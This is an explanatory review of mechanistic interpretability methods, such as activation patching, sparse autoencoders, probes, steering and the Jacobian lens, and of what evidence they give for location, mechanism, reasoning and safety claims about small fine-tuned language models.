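# What mechanistic interpretability can and cannot show about reasoning in fine-tuned language models

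## Small fine-tuned models and the kinds of claim made about them

Mechanistic interpretability studies the inside of a neural network to find out how it produces its outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set two conditions for such research. It must examine the network's own parameters or intermediate values, and it must support claims of cause and effect by intervening on them, for instance by switching a part off and observing what changes. Much of this research concerns language models, including small ones that developers have trained further to solve problems step by step. Researchers make claims of very different strength about these models. They may claim that certain parts matter for a certain answer, or that a model contains no hidden dangerous behaviour.

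### What a language model computes

A language model takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block.

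Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and every earlier one. The head gives more weight to positions whose keys better match the query, then outputs the weighted sum of the positions' value vectors. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the block's neurons), and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

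Heads and blocks both add their output to the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for each position. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The final vector is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and blocks have added to it. A researcher can remove or replace one term of that sum and see how the output changes. The terms are not independent, however, because a change in an early layer alters the input of every later one. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

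In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count 234 heads and blocks in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. Gemma 2 2B has about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its matrices). The models they examine have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

One prompt in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) places an apple in Box F, a computer in Box Q, a document in Box X and so on, and ends with "Box F contains the". The model should give "apple" a high probability. But "apple" is near the start of the text and the model predicts the next word at the end, so at least one attention head has to move information from the earlier text to the final position.

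### Chain of thought and reasoning patterns

Some problems take more than one step. When asked how many boxes fit in 6 crates that hold 17 each, a model may write, "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, so 17 × 6 = 102. Check: 102 ÷ 6 = 17." The steps before the final answer are its chain of thought. This one contains two reasoning patterns, or recurring ways of working through a problem: splitting a hard calculation into easy ones, and checking a result by reversing the operation. Backtracking from a mistake is another common pattern.

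Every token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the heads can use the written 60 and 42 when the model produces 102. But the model could also have reached 102 another way inside its layers, without using the written steps. A reasoning pattern describes the text, and the text alone does not show which parts of the model produced it or how.

### From base model to reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The result is the base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage in unusual detail for the Allen Institute for AI's models. They were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then on long texts. The 100 billion tokens deliberately included written-out reasoning. The Chinese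 company DeepSeek did not deliberately add such material to its base model's training data, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the web pages the company collected contained a good deal of reasoning, some of it in answers from OpenAI's models. A pattern that shows up in a fine-tuned model may therefore be one that the base model had already learned.

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers token by token, and these answers often include worked reasoning. When a stronger model wrote the examples, this is a form of distillation. DeepSeek distilled its large reasoning model R1 this way, by fine-tuning open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 800,000 samples. The smallest then solved 28.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3%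 for a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Reinforcement learning supplies no example to copy. The model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares answers to the same question with one another. If the model writes $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, answer $i$ receives the advantage

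$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose one of four answers is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Clipping limits how much any one update can gain from changing these probabilities, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference version of itself. If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the question does not push the model towards a correct answer. With a reward for correctness alone, GRPO works on answers that the model can already produce some of the time.

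That may be why size matters here. DeepSeek's early attempts to apply reinforcement learning directly to a 7-billion-parameter base model brought no meaningful gain on AIME. A later run on a model of the same size trained for mathematics scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Many small reasoning models are distilled before reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025), for example, applies GRPO to DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. The paper calls this its base model, but it is not one in the sense above, and comparing its internals before and after GRPO would not show what distillation had changed.

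All of these methods can adjust every parameter or only a few. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction to it, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. Because the matrices $B$ and $A$ are long and thin, they contain far fewer numbers than $W_0$. For a $W_0$ of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, a developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$.

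Neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning adds any heads or blocks, so when researchers ask whether fine-tuning builds new machinery, they are asking whether existing parts perform new functions. The answer may differ between the two methods. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices whose singular value decompositions, which break a matrix into its main directions, have very different structure. Researchers therefore need to check whether a finding about a LoRA model also holds for a fully fine-tuned one.

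### Why the subjects are small

"Small" has no fixed meaning. *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (2026) applies "tiny-to-small" to models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, while *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) includes a 12-billion-parameter model in its small panel. From here on, "small" means up to about 8 billion parameters, because interpretability work on fine-tuned reasoning deals mostly with models of that size. DeepSeek's R1, by comparison, has 671 billion parameters.

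Part of the reason is the memory and computation that large models need. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of 32 bits of memory per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 32 gigabytes and R1 needs about 2.7 terabytes. Storing the parameters at half that precision halves both figures. Interpretability multiplies the computation, because testing parts one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each.

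Access matters as much, because a researcher has to read and overwrite a model's intermediate values, which downloadable weights allow and an ordinary chat interface does not. Even the weights may not be enough for questions about fine-tuning. *Puro-2B* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-recipe models, whose developers also release the data and other materials needed to study their training. To see what fine-tuning changed, a researcher needs the model from before as well as after, and Alibaba never released the base model of Qwen3 32B. By contrast, the developers of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 published the base model, a checkpoint after each later stage, and a version with reinforcement learning applied directly to the base. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes Olmo models because researchers can use them to follow a change stage by stage.

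The drawback of this convenience is that detailed knowledge of internals tends to concern models that people have begun to replace. Li and Subramani's 2026 study uses Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, while *Puro-2B* already uses Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 for comparison.

### Four kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Subject | Example with Box F |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Which parts matter | These heads matter for the answer "apple" |
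| Mechanism | What the parts compute | The heads pass on the position of Box F in the list |
| Reasoning | How the model gets through several steps | The model updates the contents of each box after every swap and answers from the updated state |
| Safety | What the model will or will not do in use | The model will never reveal what is in Box F to a user without clearance |

Papers are often unclear about the evidence for such claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions under which its tests would support its causal conclusions. Typically, the papers relied instead on a score such as faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that a proposed circuit keeps on its own. A second audit, of 30 papers, found a similar pattern, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules. Cautious wording does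 not turn a claim into a weaker kind of claim. In a pilot study of 186 published claims, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) graded "may encode" the same way as "encodes".

A location claim needs an intervention and a fair comparison. To show that a head contributes to the answer "apple", the researcher has to switch it off, or replace its output with the output from another prompt, and see the probability of "apple" fall. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) classes the size of an activation as mainly correlational evidence, because the answer may not depend on a head that is highly active. The probability must also fall further than it does when the researcher intervenes on comparable parts. Beating a random selection proves little, because some parts matter to almost everything a model does. In one test in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), 24 components recovered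 an effect 2.42 times as well as random ones. The paper warns that with so weak a signal, a control that does not match the parts for general importance can make it look as if a pathway has been located when it has not.

Even a correct claim about which heads matter doesn't establish what they do. A head whose removal destroys the answer could be carrying the word "apple", the label F, or the right box's position, which is first in the list. To find out which, researchers copy the heads' output from a second prompt into the original run, choosing the second prompt so that each possibility leads to a different answer. For example, the second prompt might describe a book in Box A, a cup in Box X and a pen in Box R, then end with a question about Box X. After the copy, the model will answer "cup" if the heads carry the object, "document" if they carry the label X, since Box X holds the document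 in the original list, and "computer" if they carry the position, second.

Prakash and colleagues concluded from tests of this type that the model mainly uses position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, then tried longer lists. In a version of Gemma 2 2B given 20 groups of items, position governed the answer at the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. There the model relied more on two other mechanisms, one that finds the answer through the item paired with it and one that points to the answer directly. A combination of all three predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement. The results on lists of two or three groups had strongly supported the position account without revealing its limits, so a claim about a mechanism should extend only to the range of inputs tested.

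The original Box F prompt calls for one look-up and one token of output. Testing a claim about reasoning requires a longer problem. The prompt could add two instructions, to swap the contents of F and Q and then those of Q and X, and ask what is in Box X. The answer would still be "apple", but the apple would be in Box Q after the first swap. If the model works through that intermediate state, overwriting it to put the computer back in Box Q should change the final answer to "computer". The same should hold for other wordings and for longer chains of swaps. Explaining the look-up doesn't show whether any of this happens, since the same heads could look things up in a correct state, a wrong one or the original list. It also doesn't show what makes a model stop and check a step. The available methods are limited too. Most of them trace the computation behind one particular token, as Barez and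 colleagues point out, whereas R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of competition questions.

Suppose Box F holds a password, and the developer promises that the model will never reveal it to a user without clearance. That promise covers prompts nobody has tried, including those from hostile users. A complete account of the swaps would explain how the model gets the contents right, but the promise is about when the model reveals them. Other parts of the model may lead to the same disclosure, so switching off the known heads may not prevent it. Barez and colleagues stress that a causally confirmed mechanism does not automatically provide reliable control, partly because other components can compensate for a missing one. To support the promise, a developer would need tests under realistic and hostile conditions, and some reason to believe that no untested route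 to the password remains.

A safeguard can, however, work even when nobody has located the mechanism behind the behavior it catches. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a monitor that successfully detected when an appeal to authority in the prompt influenced a model, although seven activation-patching tests failed to find a compact location in the model where that influence acted. The monitor's record is a reason to expect it to catch similar cases, but it is not evidence that anyone understands the mechanism or that the written reasoning reflects it.

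## How circuits and features are found and tested

Researchers use a few techniques to support claims about a model's internals. In some, they intervene on the model and measure what changes. In others, they only read its activations, so they need a follow-up intervention to get evidence of cause and effect.

### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ as little as possible but have different answers. For the Box F task, the clean prompt could be the original one, whose answer is "apple". The corrupted prompt would keep the list and end with "Box Q contains the", so that "computer" becomes the right answer. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the clean prompt again, but overwrites one activation, say the output of one attention head at the last position, with its value from the corrupted run. The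 later layers recompute their outputs from the altered value. If "apple" becomes less likely, the head's output mattered for the answer.

One way to score the change compares the probability of the right answer in the ordinary clean run, $p_{\text{org}}$, with its probability in the patched run, $p_{\text{patch}}$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{org}}}{p_{\text{org}}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patch lowers the probability of "apple" from 0.80 to 0.20. The score is (0.20 − 0.80) / 0.80 = −0.75, so the patch has removed three quarters of the probability. A score of 0 means no effect, −1 is the lowest possible score, and a positive score means that the head's original output had been lowering the probability of "apple". Because the score is relative, a drop of 0.10 counts as −0.125 when the starting probability is 0.80 but as −0.50 when it is 0.20. An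 average over many prompts therefore gives extra weight to those with a low starting probability.

Researchers also patch in the other direction, copying a clean activation into the corrupted run to see how much of the right answer's probability returns. In another invented example, if "apple" has a probability of 0.05 in the corrupted run, 0.80 in the clean run and 0.50 after the patch, the patch has closed 0.45 of a gap of 0.75, or 60%. Barez and colleagues warn that this ratio can fall below 0 or rise far above 1, especially when the gap between the two runs is close to zero. The two directions can also give different results when two heads each supply the answer. Corrupting one head may do nothing, because the other still works, while restoring either one may be enough to bring the answer back.

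The donated activation can also come from a different model, such as a fine-tuned version of the model under study. Whatever its source, a single patch supports a claim about location for the prompts tested. Patching supports a claim about mechanism only when the researcher chooses prompts for which competing explanations predict different answers. In the Box F example, tests of this kind separated the object, the label and the position.

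### Path patching

After a head adds its output to the residual stream, every later component can use it, so an ordinary patch changes the input of all of them. Path patching changes the input of only one later component. Because the stream is a sum, the researcher can do this by giving the receiving component $v$ its usual input minus $z_u$ plus $z'_u$, where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of the sending component $u$ in the clean and corrupted runs. The researcher then measures the change in the answer as before.

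Suppose that patching head A everywhere gives a score of −0.75, and patching only the connection from A to a later head B gives −0.60. Most of A's effect can then pass through B. The other routes need not account for exactly −0.15, because the effects of separate routes do not always sum to the total.

Connections matter because some behaviour depends on several parts working together. After the sequence A B C A B, many language models predict C. Barez and colleagues describe how a two-layer transformer with no MLP blocks does this. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about the B before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer uses that information to attend to C and makes C more likely as the next token. A list of important heads would include both but would not explain the behaviour, because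 it would not show that the second head uses what the first one wrote.

Path patching alone can show which connections between a model's components affect its output, but not what information they carry. To identify that information, researchers need prompts that distinguish between the possibilities.

An algorithm called ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) applies path patching to a whole model. It starts at the output and works backwards, deleting each connection whose effect falls below a threshold. The result can depend on the threshold and on the order of deletion, and the number of connections to test grows quickly with the size of the model. The 1,188 heads and blocks of Qwen3 4B form about 705,000 pairs. Some of these pairs cannot be connected, but testing the rest one by one would still take a very large number of runs.

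### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) takes less compute because it estimates the effect of each patch without performing it. It multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. Scoring every connection takes two forward runs and one backward run, which computes all the gradients together.

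The estimate is inaccurate where the output does not change linearly with the activation. For example, an output might rise from 0 to 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, then stay at 1 for any larger activation. If the clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0, actually patching in the corrupted value would lower the output from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of zero.

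EAP-IG, which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean state. With five points in the imaginary case (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 0.8, much closer to the true effect of 1. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, define the score $S_{uv}$ of the connection from $u$ to $v$ in this way:

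$$S_{uv} = (z_u - z'_u) \cdot \bar{g}_v, \qquad \bar{g}_v = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_m}{m}.$$

The first factor is the difference between the sender's clean and corrupted outputs. The second is the average of $m$ gradients, one for each point. Point $k$ is a blend of the clean activations, with weight $k/m$, and the corrupted ones, with weight $1 - k/m$. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's output under the blend is from its clean output, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The gradient $g_k$ contains the rates at which $\mathcal{L}$ changes with each component of $v$'s input at point $k$. The dot product of the two factors is a single number.

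When $\mathcal{L}$ is this divergence, a score based on the clean point alone would be zero for every connection, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. Averaging avoids this problem. Implementations differ in what they blend. Park and colleagues describe a path between the sender's two outputs, while Li and Subramani describe one between the two inputs to the model.

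EAP-IG seems to need only a few integration points. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* tried between 2 and 50 on three tasks. With two points, the circuit for one task, comparing numbers, failed to preserve the model's performance. With three or more, the circuits for all three tasks did similarly well. The paper settled on five, which makes EAP-IG five times slower than EAP. Other uses of integrated gradients call for 20 to 300 points to approximate the integral closely.

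EAP-IG saves computation, but the same paper found that its scores do not accurately approximate the effects of real patches, even though the circuits chosen with them preserve performance well. The scores help in deciding which connections to keep, but a connection with twice the score of another does not necessarily have twice the effect. Each score also concerns a small change made on its own, so two connections that back each other up may both score low even though the answer depends on having one of them. Since EAP-IG never replaces a component's output, its scores alone cannot support even a location claim, but they do provide a shortlist for testing. Park and colleagues rank the connections, keep the highest-scoring ones, discard components left without connections, and then ablate everything outside the circuit to check that the model can still do the task.

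### Testing a circuit

That last check measures faithfulness. If $F(M)$ is the full model's performance on a task and $F(C)$ its performance with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated, faithfulness is the ratio

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)}.$$

Barez and colleagues call the same ratio sufficiency, and other authors call a circuit faithful only if it also passes the necessity test. Readers comparing papers therefore have to check which quantity each one reports. The invented results below show how the main tests work.

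| Run | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 |
| Everything outside the circuit ablated | 0.72 |
| Circuit ablated | 0.27 |
| Matched random set ablated | 0.63 |

The circuit has a faithfulness of 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. How good that score is depends on the task. If every question had two possible answers, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, so a circuit that did nothing would still score 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.56. Subtracting 0.50 from both accuracies before dividing lowers the circuit's score from 0.80 to 0.55.

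Necessity concerns the opposite intervention: how much does performance fall when the researcher ablates the circuit and leaves everything else working? In the example, the model loses 0.63 of its 0.90, or 70%. But removing any large set of parts does some damage. Li and Subramani therefore compare the circuit with a random set drawn from the rest of the model, and define necessity as the extra damage:

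$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy with random set ablated} - \text{accuracy with circuit ablated}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}.$$

That gives (0.63 − 0.27) / 0.90 = 0.40 in the example.

The random set has the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. Matching by type matters because MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the components of Llama 3.2 3B but as much as 41% of a circuit found in it. A random set that ignored type would consist almost entirely of heads, and would probably do less damage for that reason alone. A harder test compares the circuit with one from a different task, and many circuits that pass the test against random parts do poorly on it.

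A circuit can be faithful without being necessary if the model has two complete routes to the answer and the circuit contains only one of them, because the model can still use the other. A block that prepares the input for the rest of the model can be necessary even though it cannot produce any answers alone.

Neither test stops a researcher from including too much, since the whole model has a faithfulness of exactly 1. A circuit is minimal if removing any one of its parts lowers its performance. Duplicates are a problem for this test too. If two heads do the same work, removing either one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, even though removing both may stop the circuit from producing the right answer. Barez and colleagues say that circuits are seldom sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

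A circuit that does well against matched controls supports a location claim, but the explanation of what its parts do can still be wrong. Causal scrubbing tests that explanation. The researcher hypothesises what a part computes, then replaces its activations with those from other inputs that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. For instance, if a head passes on only the position of a box, its activation on one prompt about the first box should be replaceable with its activation on any other prompt about the first box. If the model's behaviour stays the same under many such substitutions, and changes as predicted under substitutions that should matter, the researcher has evidence for a mechanism.

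### Zero and mean ablation

All these tests involve switching parts off. Zero ablation does this by replacing a part's output with zeros, and mean ablation by replacing it with the part's average output over a set of prompts.

Zero ablation can make a neuron look essential to a task when it only supplies a constant. Suppose a neuron outputs 4.9, 5.0 or 5.1 depending on the prompt, and later layers have adjusted during training to an input of about 5. The neuron carries almost no information about the prompt. Replacing its output with the mean changes it by at most 0.1 and hardly affects the model, whereas replacing it with zero changes it by about 5, far outside the range the later layers were trained on, and the model may fail completely.

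Mean ablation can err in the other direction, because an average may still contain the information that the researcher meant to remove. For example, if a head passes on the position of the correct box and every test prompt asks about the first box, the head's average output also points to the first box. Mean ablation then leaves the answer intact, and the head looks irrelevant. Averaging over prompts in which the relevant fact varies fixes this. A third option, used in activation patching, is to take the replacement from a corrupted prompt, so that it is at least a value the part really produces.

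A finding is more convincing when a different method gives the same result. Li and Subramani used zero ablation for their main experiments, then repeated them with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Attention heads and MLP blocks are coarse units, and one block may contribute to many unrelated answers. The standard explanation is that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for those concepts must overlap. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers interpret as representing a concept, such as "this word names a container".

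Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for features without being told which concepts to find. An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers, $z$, most of them zero. The decoder tries to rebuild $h$ by adding up one direction for each nonzero entry. An activation of 2,000 numbers with an expansion factor of eight gives a dictionary of 16,000 possible features. In its classic form, training minimises

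$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1, \qquad z = \text{encoder}(h), \quad \hat{h} = \text{decoder}(z).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that adds up the sizes of the feature activations, weighted by $\lambda$. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Developers also fix the length of each decoder direction. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by halving every activation and doubling every direction.

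The penalty shrinks the measured strength of features that are present. If a single feature has a true strength of 1, training minimises $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and the best value of $z$ is $1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, $z$ is 0.9. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. Top-k SAEs, for example, keep the $k$ largest entries and set the others to zero.

A trained SAE produces thousands of unlabeled directions. A researcher, or another language model, reads the passages on which a feature is most active and labels it. The label may fit most of these passages but not the rest. In one failure, called absorption, a feature for words that start with S doesn't activate on "short", because a separate feature for that word also encodes its first letter. Features can also change between training runs. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half recur when researchers retrain the same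 SAE from a different random start, although frequent and clear ones tend to be stable.

So an active feature with a plausible label does not yet support any of the four claims. If ablating it on new prompts changes the answer more than ablating comparable features does, the researcher can make a location claim about the feature, just as for an attention head.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model, not the computation that produced it. A transcoder is trained on both ends of an MLP block. It takes the block's input, turns it into a few active features, and uses those features to predict the block's output:

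$$h^{\text{out}} \approx W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h^{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}}).$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak entries to zero, and training again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. Each feature has an input direction that activates it and an output direction that it adds, so a researcher can follow how features in one layer feed features in another. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. Researchers can use these transcoders to build a replacement model and draw a graph of the features behind a particular answer.

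The replacement model only approximates the original. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers swapped all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model for cross-layer transcoders, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the match exact on a single prompt by freezing the attention patterns and adding back the remaining error in each layer, but the graph then doesn't show why the heads attended where they did. A transcoder can thus support a claim about the replacement's mechanism. The graph is still a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers have to test it by intervening on that model.

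### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one set of features for several sets of activations, which may come from different layers or, for model diffing, from a base model and its fine-tuned version. For two models, the encoder combines both activations into one shared list of feature activations $z$, and each model has its own decoder. The sparsity penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the summed lengths of its two decoder directions. If a feature's direction is long in the fine-tuned model's decoder but has shrunk to near zero in the base model's, fine-tuning appears to have added that feature.

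A concept that a crosscoder finds only in the fine-tuned model may not be new, because the penalty shrinks the concept's strength in each model separately. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a strength of 1 in the fine-tuned model becomes 0.9, while a strength of 0.08 in the base model becomes zero, because keeping it would increase the penalty by more than it would reduce the error. The concept then appears new in the crosscoder, although fine-tuning only strengthened it.

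Barez and colleagues note that a different sparsity rule, which keeps the strongest activations across a batch of examples, reduces these false positives but does not eliminate them. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that represents a concept, and current methods cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one. A feature that appears in only one model is therefore just a starting point for investigation. If intervening on the feature changes the behaviour in question, researchers can make a claim about where that behaviour arises in the fine-tuned model. To claim that fine-tuning created the feature, they must also search the base model for it.

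### Probes

When a researcher already knows which concept to look for, a simpler tool than an SAE is a probe, a small classifier trained on labeled activations. In the box task, the researcher could collect activations from thousands of prompts, label each with the object in Box F, and train the probe to predict the object from the activation. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum for each possible answer, so if it predicts accurately, the activation contains the information in an easily readable form.

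A more powerful probe may succeed by memorising examples. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. If, for example, accuracy is 92% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones, the 32-point difference, called selectivity, is better evidence than the 92% alone that the model encodes the labelled property.

High selectivity still does not show that the model uses the information. The activation may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer needs, and for that reason Barez and colleagues do not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability. A probe that has only been read supports none of the four claims. Amnesic probing adds the missing intervention. If the probe's direction is $w$, the researcher removes the part of the activation that lies along it,

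$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

and lets the model continue. A clear fall in performance, larger than the fall after removing a random direction, makes a location claim possible. No change at all proves little, since the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

### Steering

Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of removing one. A common recipe takes the average activation on prompts that produce a behaviour and subtracts the average on similar prompts that do not. During a new run, the researcher adds the resulting vector $v$ to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

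$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the direction. Vectors made from requests a model refuses and requests it answers can strongly change how often the model refuses.

Such a result shows that the direction can produce the behaviour, but not that the model relies on it without steering. A large $\alpha$ can push activations into a region that no ordinary prompt reaches, and the vector may affect several concepts at once. Barez and colleagues add that a vector found on one kind of prompt may fail on another. To test whether a direction matters in ordinary use, researchers also remove it from unsteered runs and see whether the behaviour weakens. Together, the two results support a location claim about the direction when random vectors of the same length are included for comparison, but they do not explain how the later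 layers turn that direction into a refusal.

### The Jacobian lens

A lens translates an activation into words. The oldest version, the logit lens, converts the residual stream at a middle layer into token scores, using the step that the model normally applies only after its last layer. This assumes that middle layers represent words the same way the last layer does, which is often untrue.

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method estimates how a small change in a middle layer would affect the final layer. A Jacobian is a matrix of such rates of change, one for each pair of an input number and an output number. For layer $\ell$, the lens uses the average

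$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

taken over 1,000 prompts, over positions $t$, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual conversion $W_U$ gives a ranked list of tokens:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Later positions count, so a word can rank high even if the model is not about to write it. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to bring up a word from its use in one prompt. Given "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", a good lens should show "Mars" at some middle layer, although "Mars" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

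The J-lens covers only concepts that are a single token in the vocabulary, whereas natural language autoencoders describe an activation in whole sentences. In roughly the first third of the model, its readings are mostly noise. Part of the problem comes from averaging over position pairs. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that a small share of these pairs accounts for most of the signal, and proposed leaving the others out. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changed how the gradients pass back through the model to limit the build-up of errors. After the words "The athlete Michael Jordan", the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens missed the concept in the early layers and did not show it until layer 20.

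In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) used *Circuits Updates* to describe the J++ lens, which combines several repairs to the original lens. It sorts a layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also adopts the R-lens's treatment of gradients and filters out tokens that appear without good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original directly. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

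The case for these lenses is weaker on small models. The R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models tested, and its advantage grew with model size. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the older logit lens in all 11 layers examined. That test used a 2019 model and 30 text sequences, then 150, far fewer than the original 1,000. The result is a reason to check the J-lens on each small model before relying on it, but it hardly refutes the method. On newer open models, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that directions chosen by the lens had more consistent effects across positions and contexts than random directions.

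In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, an outside reader expects the lens to be useful in practice, though limited, for tasks such as generating hypotheses about odd behaviour. A reading of "Mars" is such a hypothesis and supports none of the four claims on its own, but the lens also supplies the directions needed for a test. A researcher can measure how strongly an activation points towards "Mars" and towards "Neptune", swap the two values, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the answer changes from "red" to "blue", and similar swaps work for other planets and other questions, the researcher has evidence for a mechanism in which the model first finds the planet and then uses it to find the colour. A claim about reasoning would need the same kind of test at each step of a longer problem, including the steps the model writes down.

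## Three views of what these analyses can deliver

Researchers who use the same techniques disagree about what those techniques can achieve. Reverse engineers want to understand a model's parts and their interactions thoroughly enough to explain what it does. Statistical critics treat any such explanation as an estimate that should come with a measure of its uncertainty and outperform rival explanations. Pragmatists care less about whether an explanation is complete than about how much it helps with a safety task.

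### Taking the whole model apart

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) described the reverse engineers' aim: break a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole, work out what each one does and how they interact, and then reason about the entire network. The result would be something like a program's source code. Running a program shows only what it does with the inputs tried, but someone who can read the code may find a line that handles an input nobody has entered yet.

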